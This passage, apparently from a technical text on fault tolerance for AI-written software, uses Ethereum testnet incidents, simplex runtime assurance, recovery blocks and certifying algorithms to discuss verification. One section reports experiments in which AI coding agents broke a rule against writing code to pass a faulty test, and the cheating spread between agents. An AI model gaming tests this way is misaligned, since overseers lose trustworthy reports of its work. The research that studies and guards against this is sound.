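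Nodes with the corrected software still could not easily return to the valid chain. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that once a consensus client sees a justified checkpoint, it ignores any block that does not descend from it. The rule protects the network from switching back and forth between chains, but here it kept corrected nodes on the wrong one. Developers had to add a way to reject the bad block by hand and to connect nodes directly to others on the valid chain.

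Many validators also risked losing part of their stake, because Ethereum penalises those who vote for conflicting chains. One developer proposed that they all accept the penalty together to speed up recovery. Another objected that people with real money at stake on the main network would never agree to this. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #207 Writeup* reports that Holesky began finalising blocks again on 10 March, after about two weeks. By then about a million validators were waiting to leave. The queue would have taken a year or more to clear, so developers launched a replacement network, Hoodi, which Beiko (2025) announced on 18 March in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*.

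Every Ethereum node counts the votes itself instead of relying on a central voter, and different teams wrote the counting code. But all the nodes follow the same voting rule, and that rule made the majority's mistake hard to reverse. A conventional N-version system often has one voter program, and a fault in it can make it discard three correct outputs. Running several copies of the voter protects against broken hardware but not against a bug that every copy shares. Designers can have separate teams write the voters, or keep a single voter simple enough to verify.

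Holesky also shows how shared input data can defeat a vote. Consensus clients rely on execution clients to check whether a block is valid, and ChainSafe had paired all its Lodestar validators with Geth. Having an independently written consensus client made no difference, because Geth returned the wrong result.

Shared sensors cause the same problem. If three versions all read one faulty altimeter, they calculate the same wrong height, and the voter detects no disagreement. Giving each version its own altimeter protects against one breaking. Some conditions make every altimeter of one type read wrong, so protecting against them requires using different types or measuring different quantities. For example, one version of a reactor shutdown system could monitor temperature and another pressure.

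ChainSafe now plans to spread its validators equally over the five execution clients. If all of Holesky's stake had been spread this way, the three faulty clients would have had 60% of the votes. That is less than the two-thirds needed to justify the wrong chain, so the network would have stalled instead.

### A fault that other clients contained

Ethereum's main network had a better outcome on 4 December 2025, when nearly all nodes running the consensus client Prysm became overloaded. Some nodes that had fallen behind were sending outdated votes, and Prysm recalculated old states of the chain to check them, sometimes hundreds of times at once. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours and participation fell to 75%. This was still above the two-thirds needed to finalise blocks, and users noticed little. Prysm's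 validators recovered after restarting with a different setting.

Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, credits client diversity with limiting the effect of Prysm's failure. If Prysm had run more than a third of the network, the failure would have stopped blocks from becoming final. But the recovery also reduced diversity, and Lighthouse may have had more than 56% of the network a week later. A client with over two-thirds could make an invalid chain final by itself.

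A failure in May 2023 had been harder to contain because outdated votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, although Prysm ran only about a third of the network. Lighthouse discarded the outdated votes and kept working. The network stopped finalising blocks for four epochs (about 25 minutes), and for nine epochs the next day, but recovered without intervention both times. In both years the overloaded clients mostly failed to vote, which a voting system can tolerate more easily than a wrong vote.

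### When every version follows the wrong rule

Pectra reached Sepolia on 5 March 2025, nine days after the Holesky failure. This time every execution client failed, because they all followed the specification. *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (van der Wijden, 2025) explains that EIP-6110 then required clients to treat every record from the deposit contract as a deposit, and to report an error if the format was wrong. Sepolia's contract accepts deposits only from holders of a special token, so it also produces a record of each token transfer. These records are 32 bytes long instead of the 576 that the clients expected. Whenever a node tried to include a transaction with such a record, it got an error and produced an empty block.

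Voting could not have helped, because all the clients agreed. The teams wrote a fix that ignored the unexpected records, but they had to install it on all nodes at the same time, since corrected and uncorrected clients would have followed different chains. Ambiguous wording is a milder version of this problem, and in the launch interceptor experiment it caused the same misreading in several AI-written programs.

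One countermeasure is to have two authors write separate specifications from the customer's requirements. If some teams work from one and the rest from the other, a mistake in one specification affects only some of the versions, and comparing outputs can expose it. Two specifications are enough for a system that runs two versions and stops when their outputs differ. A majority vote among three versions needs three specifications, because otherwise two versions would share a specification and could outvote the third with the same mistake.

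Two authors can still make the same mistake if they are missing the same knowledge. *Who Moved My Testnet?* (2025) notes that most people did not know Sepolia's deposit contract differed from the main network's. A second author who did not know this would probably have written the same faulty rule.

The method is weaker still if one author writes both specifications. An author who has forgotten the century rule will leave it out of both the English and the formal description of the calendar function. Writing the specification twice may reveal slips and vague wording, but it cannot supply a fact the author does not know. AI models have the same problem. In the earlier experiment with formal specifications, wrong pairs had the same wrong meaning only slightly less often when models wrote them in two languages instead of one.

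### Libraries and compilers

Versions can also share code that none of the teams wrote. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers, so a fault in it would have been in all 27 versions. *Sepolia Pectra Fork* records that in March 2025 Nethermind's developers traced some crashes to a cryptographic library called BLST and warned that other clients might use it too. Besu's team is replacing outside libraries in the most critical parts of its client with its own code.

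Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025) describes a library fault that did not spread. A program that assembles Ethereum blocks used an outdated copy of Reth code that lacked a change needed for new network settings. For 55 minutes, almost all of the program's blocks were invalid, but the rest of the network rejected them.

Writing versions in different languages usually gives them different compilers and libraries, but libraries for two languages may still call the same C code. A project therefore has to list what each version depends on, including indirect dependencies, and either replace the shared parts or verify them. The list also helps against deliberate tampering, since changing one shared library can affect every version.

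### Tests written by the author of the code

A shared test suite removes the same faults from every version and leaves the same ones behind. When AI writes the code, the same model may also write the specification and the tests. An error in its interpretation of the task can then appear in all three, and the code can pass the tests despite being wrong.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well models' tests caught faults in the models' own code. They asked five models to solve standard Python exercises and kept programs whose faults were hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program but passed on a correct one. Tests that the model wrote after the code, in the same session, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new session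 from only the task description.

The tests ran nearly all of the code in both cases, so coverage does not explain the difference. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faults less, but they still detected more of them. This suggests that models that had seen the faulty code were more likely to expect the wrong output. Prompting them to reason step by step about the code did not solve the problem.

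*Coding Triangle* (2025) also points to the expected outputs. Models' programs did better on tests the models had written than on the real tests, by up to 40%. When the models chose the inputs but a correct program supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5%.

Using a different model to write the tests may matter less than hiding the code. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined programs that models had repaired after changes to a library. A model that misread the library's release notes tended to write tests that agreed with the misreading. But on average, a model's tests let through 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models' wrong repairs. The test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence. A different model may be more useful as a reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found by two reviewers overlapped by 52% if both used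 the same model, and by 37 to 46% if they used different ones.

Even tests written without seeing the code can be poor. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from specifications alone and ran them on correct and incorrect programs. Claude Fable 5's tests rejected only 13% of the wrong programs, though this figure comes from seven projects. GLM-5.2's tests rejected 84% of the wrong programs but also 58% of the correct ones, so a failed test was weak evidence of which program was at fault. Somebody still has to check the expected outputs against the customer's intentions, or get them from a trusted oracle.

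### Keeping the writers apart

AI agents that work in a common folder or chat can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

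Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first of Vaid's 17 experiments, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied text would not have revealed the influence.

Rejecting the cheats was only partly effective. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

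These experiments measured forbidden shortcuts on tasks with no honest way to pass every test, so they do not show how easily ordinary mistakes spread. But they undermine the difficulty function's assumption that each version is a separate draw from its source. If every task is equally tempting and each agent cheats 7% of the time, two isolated agents both cheat on about 0.5% of tasks. If the second agent instead sees the first one's accepted cheats and copies 94% of them, both cheat on 6.6%.

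Agents that write versions therefore need to be isolated from one another. Each should start in a new session with its own folder and have no access to the other versions, their test results, rejected attempts, or any shared chat or memory. A new session matters because agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of later problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Agents can still send questions about the specification to a coordinator who gives every agent the same answer, but the answers need as much checking as the specification, because a wrong one reaches every version.

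## How a verified fallback controller contains an untrusted one

A vote protects a system only when enough of the versions handle the demand correctly. *Runtime assurance* doesn't need a majority, and people have to verify only the monitor and the fallback it switches to.

The best-known design of this kind is the *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha worked on from the 1990s. Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity". The system uses a complex program for performance and relies on a simple one for safety.

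### Four parts and one rule

The *advanced controller* runs the machine in normal operation. It can be a neural network, a large AI-written program or anything else that performs well, and nobody has to verify it. The *fallback controller* is simpler and usually slower, and its designers prove that it keeps the machine safe. The *monitor*, which also needs verifying, selects at regular intervals which of the two controls the machine.

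The fourth part is the *recoverable set*, the states from which the designers have proved that the fallback controller can keep the machine safe. A state is everything about the machine that affects what happens next, such as its position, speed and heading. A state can be safe without being recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but no brakes can stop it in time.

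The monitor accepts a command only if the state will stay recoverable until the next check, whatever the advanced controller does in the meantime. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts the command, the state is still recoverable at the next check. If it rejects the command, the fallback controller takes over from a recoverable state, which is the situation its proof covers. Either way, the state is recoverable at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every later check.

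The argument holds however many fatal faults the advanced controller's code contains, even if somebody planted them, provided they cannot affect the other parts. The advanced controller's verification margin is therefore unlimited for this kind of safety, but the monitor, the fallback controller and the model of the machine used in the proofs still have little or none.

The monitor also doesn't have to determine the right command. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha points out that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but possible to tell whether the machine can recover from the resulting state. The monitor allows a command that passes this test. Sha compares the problem to a pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump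 has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can.

A car that brakes at a rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, which is 40 m here. A monitor that waited until the obstacle was 40 m away would act too late, though, because the advanced controller could accelerate until the next check. At full acceleration the car covers 2.0 m in 0.1 seconds and reaches 20.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs 41.2 m to stop. The monitor must therefore take over once the obstacle is nearer than about 43.2 m. If T is the time between checks and a is the greatest possible acceleration, the general formula is

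distance needed = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

The cause of a bad command makes no difference, because a missing minus sign and a badly trained neural network can both accelerate the car by at most 3 m/s². If the monitor knows the exact command and can rely on the car to carry it out, it can be a little less strict. For example, coasting until the next check requires a distance of only 42.0 m. Checking less often has a much larger effect, raising the distance to 74.4 m with one check per second.

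Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The car needs 53.5 m to stop, but the monitor still doesn't take control until the obstacle is 43.2 m away. In the worst case the car hits it at about 9 m/s (33 km/h), even though the programmers implemented the monitor and the fallback controller exactly as designed. The assumed braking rate is then as critical as the one fatal line in a 100,000-line program. A designer can use 4 m/s² in the formula instead, but then the monitor takes control 10 m earlier on dry roads too.

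Physical damage can change how a machine moves, so the recoverable set for the undamaged machine may no longer apply. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address this problem in *RSimplex*. Their example is a cart that balances a pole and has more friction after its wheels are damaged. They added a second monitor, which estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model and switches to a more robust fallback controller if the difference is too large. Their proof still requires known limits on the size of the change and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, which would exclude a broken brake but perhaps not a wet road.

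### Giving control back

After the fallback controller takes over, the monitor needs a rule for when to hand control back. The simplest rule is to do so as soon as the advanced controller's commands are acceptable again. This is safe, but it can make the machine jerk. In the car example, if the fallback controller takes over at 43.1 m, it brakes for 0.2 seconds, which slows the car enough for the monitor to hand back control. If the advanced controller then accelerates again, the fallback controller takes over again 0.1 seconds later.

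One remedy is to keep the fallback controller in control for a minimum time after it takes over. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) set this time at 12.45 seconds for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of a planned path. That was the longest the fallback controller had needed to settle in simulations. The newer design in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed time. Its monitor returns control when the robot is close to the path and nearly aligned with it, well inside the recoverable set.

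The same reasoning works for quantities other than distance. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues designed a rover that must never run out of power, although it has no map of the charging stations. The fallback is to retrace the route to the last station it passed. At each check, the battery must therefore hold enough energy to drive at full power until the next check, turn around, and retrace both that stretch and the earlier route to the station.

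In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of energy out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The monitor wasted very little of the battery's capacity, but the simulation included no steering or measurement errors. The proof also assumes the rover can stop instantly.

The rover has separate programs for planning the mission and for navigating, each with its own fallback. When the planner switches to its fallback, the navigator must too, because only the navigator's fallback guarantees that the return trip will stay within the energy budget. If the programs switched independently, the rover could run out of power even if both worked as designed.

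### Sha's three conditions and the Boeing 777

Sha lists three properties that people must verify in such a system. The first is protection, meaning that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the fallback controller or the software that connects the two. If everything runs on one computer, a fault in the advanced controller might overwrite the fallback controller's memory or crash the operating system. Sha's group worked on putting the fallback controller on a programmable chip, where operating-system faults could not affect it.

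The second is that the simple component has to run on time. In the car example, if the brakes come on even 0.1 seconds late while the car is still accelerating, the car can hit the obstacle at almost 6 m/s.

The third condition, which Sha calls fault tolerance, is that the simple component must work correctly despite every fault the design is supposed to handle. Ariane 5's standby unit did not meet this condition, because the fault that shut down the active unit had already shut down the standby.

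Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Boeing had decided against separately written versions of the aircraft's flight control software, but the software does include a second, simpler controller. The normal controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

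A long service record is good evidence but not proof, and this one comes from another aircraft. It is relevant only to the extent that the new aircraft places similar demands on the controller. The same limit applied to the Ariane 4 software reused on Ariane 5.

### What each variant asks people to trust

Newer designs differ mainly in how they establish that a state is recoverable, but all of them depend on sensors and a model of the machine.

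The check that needs the least computation during operation uses a recoverable set that designers have worked out in advance. For the car, they can subtract the stopping distance, v²/10, from the distance to the obstacle. At 43.2 m and 20 m/s, this leaves a margin of 3.2 m. Under full braking the margin stays constant, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the obstacle, so it cannot fall below zero. A function that proves in this way that the fallback controller always keeps the system in the safe region is called a barrier certificate. If the brakes delivered only 4 m/s², the margin would gradually disappear and the proof would fail.

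In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues used such functions to find recoverable sets. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies the method to a small power grid in which a neural network controls the voltage. For complicated machines, the sets that designers can prove recoverable are often much smaller than the true ones, so the monitor switches to the fallback controller earlier than necessary.

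*Reachability analysis* calculates every state the machine could reach within a given time. The exact set usually has a complicated curved shape, so programs enclose it in a simpler, larger one. The excess grows with every step, so a long prediction can become too imprecise to be useful. Analysis during operation can focus on the current situation, but it may not finish before the next command is due. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses further analysis during operation to enlarge a set calculated in advance.

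A *safety filter* changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of switching to another controller. Suppose the car is 42.5 m from the obstacle and the advanced controller asks for an acceleration of 3 m/s². A simplex monitor would make the car brake hard, while a filter could reduce the acceleration to about 1.2 m/s². The filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Jäger and colleagues (2026) warn that the solver may finish late or find no solution, and that near the boundary the commands may switch rapidly back and forth. They also have doubts about blending, which averages the two controllers' commands, because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the car straight into it.

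In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the verified fallback controller with an unverified planner and a verified checker. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the planner adds a series of commands that should bring the machine to safety. For a car, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a halt. The checker works out where the whole plan would lead. If the machine would stay safe indefinitely, the checker stores the plan and the machine carries out the first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the previously stored plan.

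The proof is that the machine starts with a safe plan and the checker replaces a plan only with another safe one, so a safe plan is always available. The planner may contain any number of faults, so an AI could write both the controller and the planner. But the checker must be correct, and somebody has to supply the first safe plan.

A checker that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the advanced controller always keeps control if its commands never make recovery impossible, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. In one simulation, neural networks steered groups of F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the checker, but with it 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance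 of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues later added a form of blending in which the checker still has to approve the result. They note that the method is unsuitable if the checks time out too often.

Designers can also provide several fallback controllers. The 2026 robot design has two, and its monitor accepts a command if at least one could still recover. One drives at 1 m/s and copes with more situations, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. Once the robot has started to recover, the monitor can switch from the slower controller to the faster one. For each controller, the designers calculated separate recoverable sets for gentle and sharp curves, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop. During operation, the monitor uses only the sets for the curves just ahead, so it can accept more commands on a straight stretch. Safety therefore also depends on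 the monitor's estimate of the curves.

In simulations with two fallback controllers, the robot was on average 0.44 m from the path when the monitor took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each controller alone. This gain is small, and it requires a second proof and an extra set of switching rules. Adhikary and Dey (2026) argue in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods have a different weakness, which is that they set no deadline for bringing a machine back on course.

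| Variant | What people must trust, besides the sensors and the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable set calculated in advance | The proof of the set, the monitor and the fallback controller | Often takes over too early |
| Reachability analysis during operation | The analysis program and the fallback controller | May not finish in time |
| Safety filter | The barrier function and the solver | May find no solution, or switch rapidly |
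| Black-Box Simplex | The checker and the first safe plan | Frequent timeouts hurt performance |
| Several fallback controllers | Every fallback controller, its sets and the extra switching rules | More to verify |

### The cost of switching too often

A cautious monitor can cancel the benefit of an advanced controller. In a 2025 paper, Jäger and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a robot and simulated 30 runs of each controller on a 70 m track with sharp corners.

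| Controller | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fallback controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Both, with a monitor | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Standard controller for such robots | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

The monitor kept the robot within the 1 m limit, but the average speed fell by a third. The combined system was practically no faster than the fallback controller alone and strayed further from the path. The minimum stay of 12.45 seconds helps explain this, because at 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 m in that time, most of the way to the next corner. On a gently curving track the monitor hardly intervened, and the combined system averaged 0.543 m/s, compared with 0.498 m/s for the fallback controller.

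On the track with sharp corners, the standard controller was almost twice as fast as the combined system and strayed only slightly further. In 2026 the group used versions of the standard controller as their fallback controllers. A better fallback controller can evidently help more than a more sophisticated advanced controller.

Being cautious also did not make the robot's recoverable set reliable. The group had estimated it from about 1.2 million simulated recoveries, in which a robot starting inside the set never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. But when they deliberately used a badly trained neural network as the advanced controller, the robot strayed 0.936 m under the monitor's supervision. This was still within the limit, but the path had sharper corners than the simulated recoveries had included. Even in a problem this simple, many simulations are therefore weaker evidence than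 a proof.

The architecture also does not ensure that the machine finishes its job, since a car that never moves is safe from hitting a stationary obstacle. Phan and colleagues explain that the monitor looks only one period ahead, so it cannot detect that a task will never be finished. But it can enforce a deadline. They designed a second version of the rover whose usual planner may choose a route that takes too long. The monitor switches to a simple planner, which selects one target after another, while there is still time to reach them all.

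### A fighter jet and a delivery robot

The clearest success in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It follows the same pattern, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system pulls it up. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An Air Force tester told DefenceTalk that 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004.

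The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of the pilots was a trainee who had passed out in a turn. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. That figure describes what the system should be able to do, and the counts of saves do not include any crashes it failed to prevent.

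Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so the system would be useless to them if it took over early. Air Force Magazine describes a save during a steep strafing attack in which the system intervened a fraction of a second before impact. As in the car example, the point of no return depends on speed as well as distance, so the system can also act from much higher up if the aircraft is diving fast. In a case described by Fighter Sweep, it began to recover a student pilot's aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

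The 2026 delivery robot had less success in its first tests on real hardware. Jäger and colleagues had simulated 4,000 runs in which the advanced controller suddenly steered the wrong way. The monitor checked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, as the theory required, and the simulated robot always stayed within 1 m of the path. The researchers then injected faults into the real robot on three circular tracks, using each fallback controller alone and both together.

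| How far ahead the monitor looked | Greatest distance from the path | Combinations that broke the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The proof assumed that the robot reaches any speed and turning rate instantly and that its wheels never slip. The real robot needed time to respond, so it left the recoverable set before the fallback controller could turn it around. When the monitor looked further ahead, it acted earlier and left room for the delay. But Jäger and colleagues found by experiment how far ahead it should look, so the case for the real robot's safety rests on tests as well as the proof. They suggest including wheel slip, delays and limits on acceleration in future proofs.

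On the real robot, with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, each fallback controller kept the robot within the limit when used alone. With both available, the robot broke the limit on two of the three tracks because the monitor switched to the faster controller during a recovery. In the simulations, adding the second fallback controller had shown a small benefit.

The group later let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track, with the monitor checking 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path, and the monitor intervened about once per run, each time for roughly a second or less. In the tests on circular tracks, a check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds available. Sha's timeliness condition depends on the slowest check, which took almost 150 times as long as the average.

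### What the monitor can see

The car example assumed that the distance to the obstacle was known. In a self-driving car, that distance may come from a neural network that processes camera images, and if the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will not react. The monitor's rule still holds for every obstacle reported to it. The problem is easier for an F-16 in this respect because the ground does not move.

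Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose an underlying simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The models help build an explicit description of the surroundings that lists objects, their positions and how certain each one is. They warn that perception errors carry over into this description, so the rest of the system should not assume it is correct. A component should report when its confidence is low, so that the monitor can slow the vehicle down or switch to the fallback controller. This does not help when the network reports high confidence in a wrong result, so the monitor also needs a second source of information, such as radar, that does not pass through the same network.

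## Checking results when there is no machine to control

Most AI-written code does jobs like sorting records, calculating bills or changing server settings. It doesn't drive a vehicle, so it has no stopping distance and no obvious recoverable set. But Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, points out that the simplex architecture can combine other algorithms as well as controllers. In an ordinary program, the monitor checks a result before anything uses it, and the fallback is a simpler program that does the same job.

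### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle introduced this arrangement in 1975, before simplex, as the *recovery block*. A recovery block has a primary program, one or more alternates, and an *acceptance test* that checks an output before the rest of the system uses it. Randell and Xu (2025) recount this history in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*.

*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, sets out the steps. The primary runs first. If its output passes the test, the system uses it and ignores the alternates. If the primary crashes, runs too long or fails the test, the system restores the state from before the primary started, runs the first alternate and applies the same test. If every alternate fails, the block fails. If that block sits inside a larger one, the larger block then restores its own earlier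 state and tries its own alternate.

The system saves a variable's old value just before the program first changes it in each block, because copying the entire memory at the start of the block would be too slow. Restoring those values undoes all the primary's changes to the variables, so the alternate can start without anyone diagnosing the fault first.

Unlike N-version programming, a recovery block needs no majority and usually runs only one program. If the test is perfect, one correct alternate is enough. But if the test accepts a wrong output, the block returns it without trying the remaining alternates. Suppose the primary gives a wrong output with probability f and the test misses a wrong output with probability g. In Melliar-Smith's analysis, which assumes that programs and tests fail independently, a simple block returns a wrong output with probability of about fg. If f is 1 in 1,000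 and g is 1 in 10, that is about 1 in 10,000. A better test lowers this probability directly, while adding a third or fourth alternate hardly changes it.

### Sorting a list with an untrusted program

Sha uses sorting to show how a test can be complete. In the example, engineers have verified a bubble sort, which is simple but slow, and want to use a fast sorting program that they cannot verify.

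A correct output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 2, 2 is sorted but is missing the 3, while the output 1, 3, 2 has the right items in the wrong order. Checking only one condition would let one of these wrong outputs through.

Sha meets the first condition by limiting what the fast sort can do. The two sorting programs run in separate virtual machines, and the fast sort can change the list only through a small verified component called permute. Permute can rearrange items, for example by swapping two of them, but cannot add, delete or alter any. Each swap leaves the same items in the list, so any number of swaps does too, even if the fast sort is faulty.

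The second condition requires a final check that compares each item with the next. A timer based on the fast sort's promised speed handles a program that never finishes. If the time runs out or the order is wrong, the bubble sort takes over. It can start from the half-sorted list because all the original items are still there.

For a million items, a good fast sort needs about 20 million comparisons and the final check needs 999,999. The fallback, a bubble sort, may need 500 billion. At 100 million comparisons a second, the fast sort takes 0.2 seconds, the check 0.01 seconds and the bubble sort about 83 minutes. The check adds little time and the output is always correct, but a user who needs the list within a minute would still count the fallback as a failure. Sha notes that engineers can improve the worst case by verifying a faster sort.

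Melliar-Smith gives an older sorting example with a weaker test, which checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. This takes less work than comparing the output's items with the input's, but for the input 3, 1, 2, the test would accept 2, 2, 2.

### Answers that come with evidence

The sorting program could also return evidence that the first condition holds, by giving each output item's position in the original list. A checker would then confirm that the item at each position matches and that no position appears twice. A program that returns such evidence is a *certifying algorithm*.

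*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) traces part of the idea's history to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms. One LEDA program checked whether a network could be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers a drawing with no crossings of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way. The developers took days to find the fault, and then adopted the rule that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check.

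The method works particularly well for some optimisation problems. Suppose a tennis club wants to hold as many singles games as possible at the same time. Ana will play Ben, Carl, Dana or Eve. Eve, Finn and Gus will all play one another, and no other games are possible. The program proposes two games, Ana against Ben and Eve against Finn. Seven players are enough for three games, so the club may wonder whether the program has missed a better schedule.

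Every possible game either involves Ana or is between two of Eve, Finn and Gus. Ana can play only one game at a time, and Eve, Finn and Gus can form only one pair at a time, so no schedule can have more than two games at once. A limit like this on the best possible result is called a dual bound. The proposed schedule reaches this bound, so it is optimal.

For larger clubs, the program gives each player a numerical label. In this example Ana gets 1, Eve, Finn and Gus get 2, and the others get 0. The checker then makes three tests:

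- No player is in two of the proposed games.
- Every possible game involves a player labelled 1, or two players who share a label of 2 or more.
- The number of proposed games equals the bound, which is the number of players labelled 1 plus, for each higher label, half the players with that label, rounded down. Here it is 1 + 1 = 2.

The checker goes through the players and possible games once, so with n players and m possible games, its work grows in proportion to n + m. Standard fast algorithms for finding the schedule take up to about m√n steps. For 10,000 players and 100,000 possible games, the checker needs roughly 110,000 steps and the scheduler up to about 10 million, ignoring how long each step takes. The checker is also far shorter than the program that finds the schedule, and *Certifying Algorithms* notes that a developer could keep the main program secret and publish only the checker.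 An AI-written scheduler that nobody had read would be just as acceptable if its answers passed the check.

Even a short checker can contain a fault. According to Alkassar and colleagues, an earlier published version of this one left out the first test, so it would have accepted a schedule in which Ana played Ben and Carl at the same time, since that also makes two games. The group later proved that a version written in C was correct.

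Researchers know more than 100 certifying algorithms. *Certifying Combinatorial Optimization* (Oertel, 2026) covers general solvers for problems such as planning and scheduling. These solvers can write a proof of their answer for a separate program to check. On hard problems, the proof may be very long, and checking it can take about as long as finding the answer.

### Tests that accept plausible mistakes

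Many tasks have no complete check. A program can confirm that a summary of a contract is under 200 words, but it can't easily confirm that the summary includes everything important. For other tasks, a complete check exists but takes much more computation than the task itself. Melliar-Smith's example is a heap, a data structure that keeps the largest or smallest item easy to find. Adding an item to a heap of a million items takes about 20 steps, while checking the whole heap takes about a million comparisons.

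Melliar-Smith proposed checking each change rather than the whole structure. The test confirms that the operation changed the right items correctly and changed nothing else. If the heap was valid before and every operation passes, the heap stays valid. The recovery system already records which variables the program has changed, so it could help check that nothing else changed. But Melliar-Smith expected that a rigorous test would often take about as much work as the calculation it checks, and thought the usual suggestion of 10% was optimistic.

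A partial test may also miss exactly the faults that remain in a finished program. Developers probably run most of the acceptance test's checks before release, so any fault they overlook has already passed those checks. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks should help new, little-tested programs considerably but could not, on their own, make flight-control software reliable enough. A test written by the same model as the code can be even weaker.

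### Effects that nobody can undo

Restoring variables does not undo an email or a bank transfer. Suppose a payroll program pays 4,000 employees one at a time and fails its acceptance test at the end. By then the money has been sent, and running the alternate would pay everyone twice.

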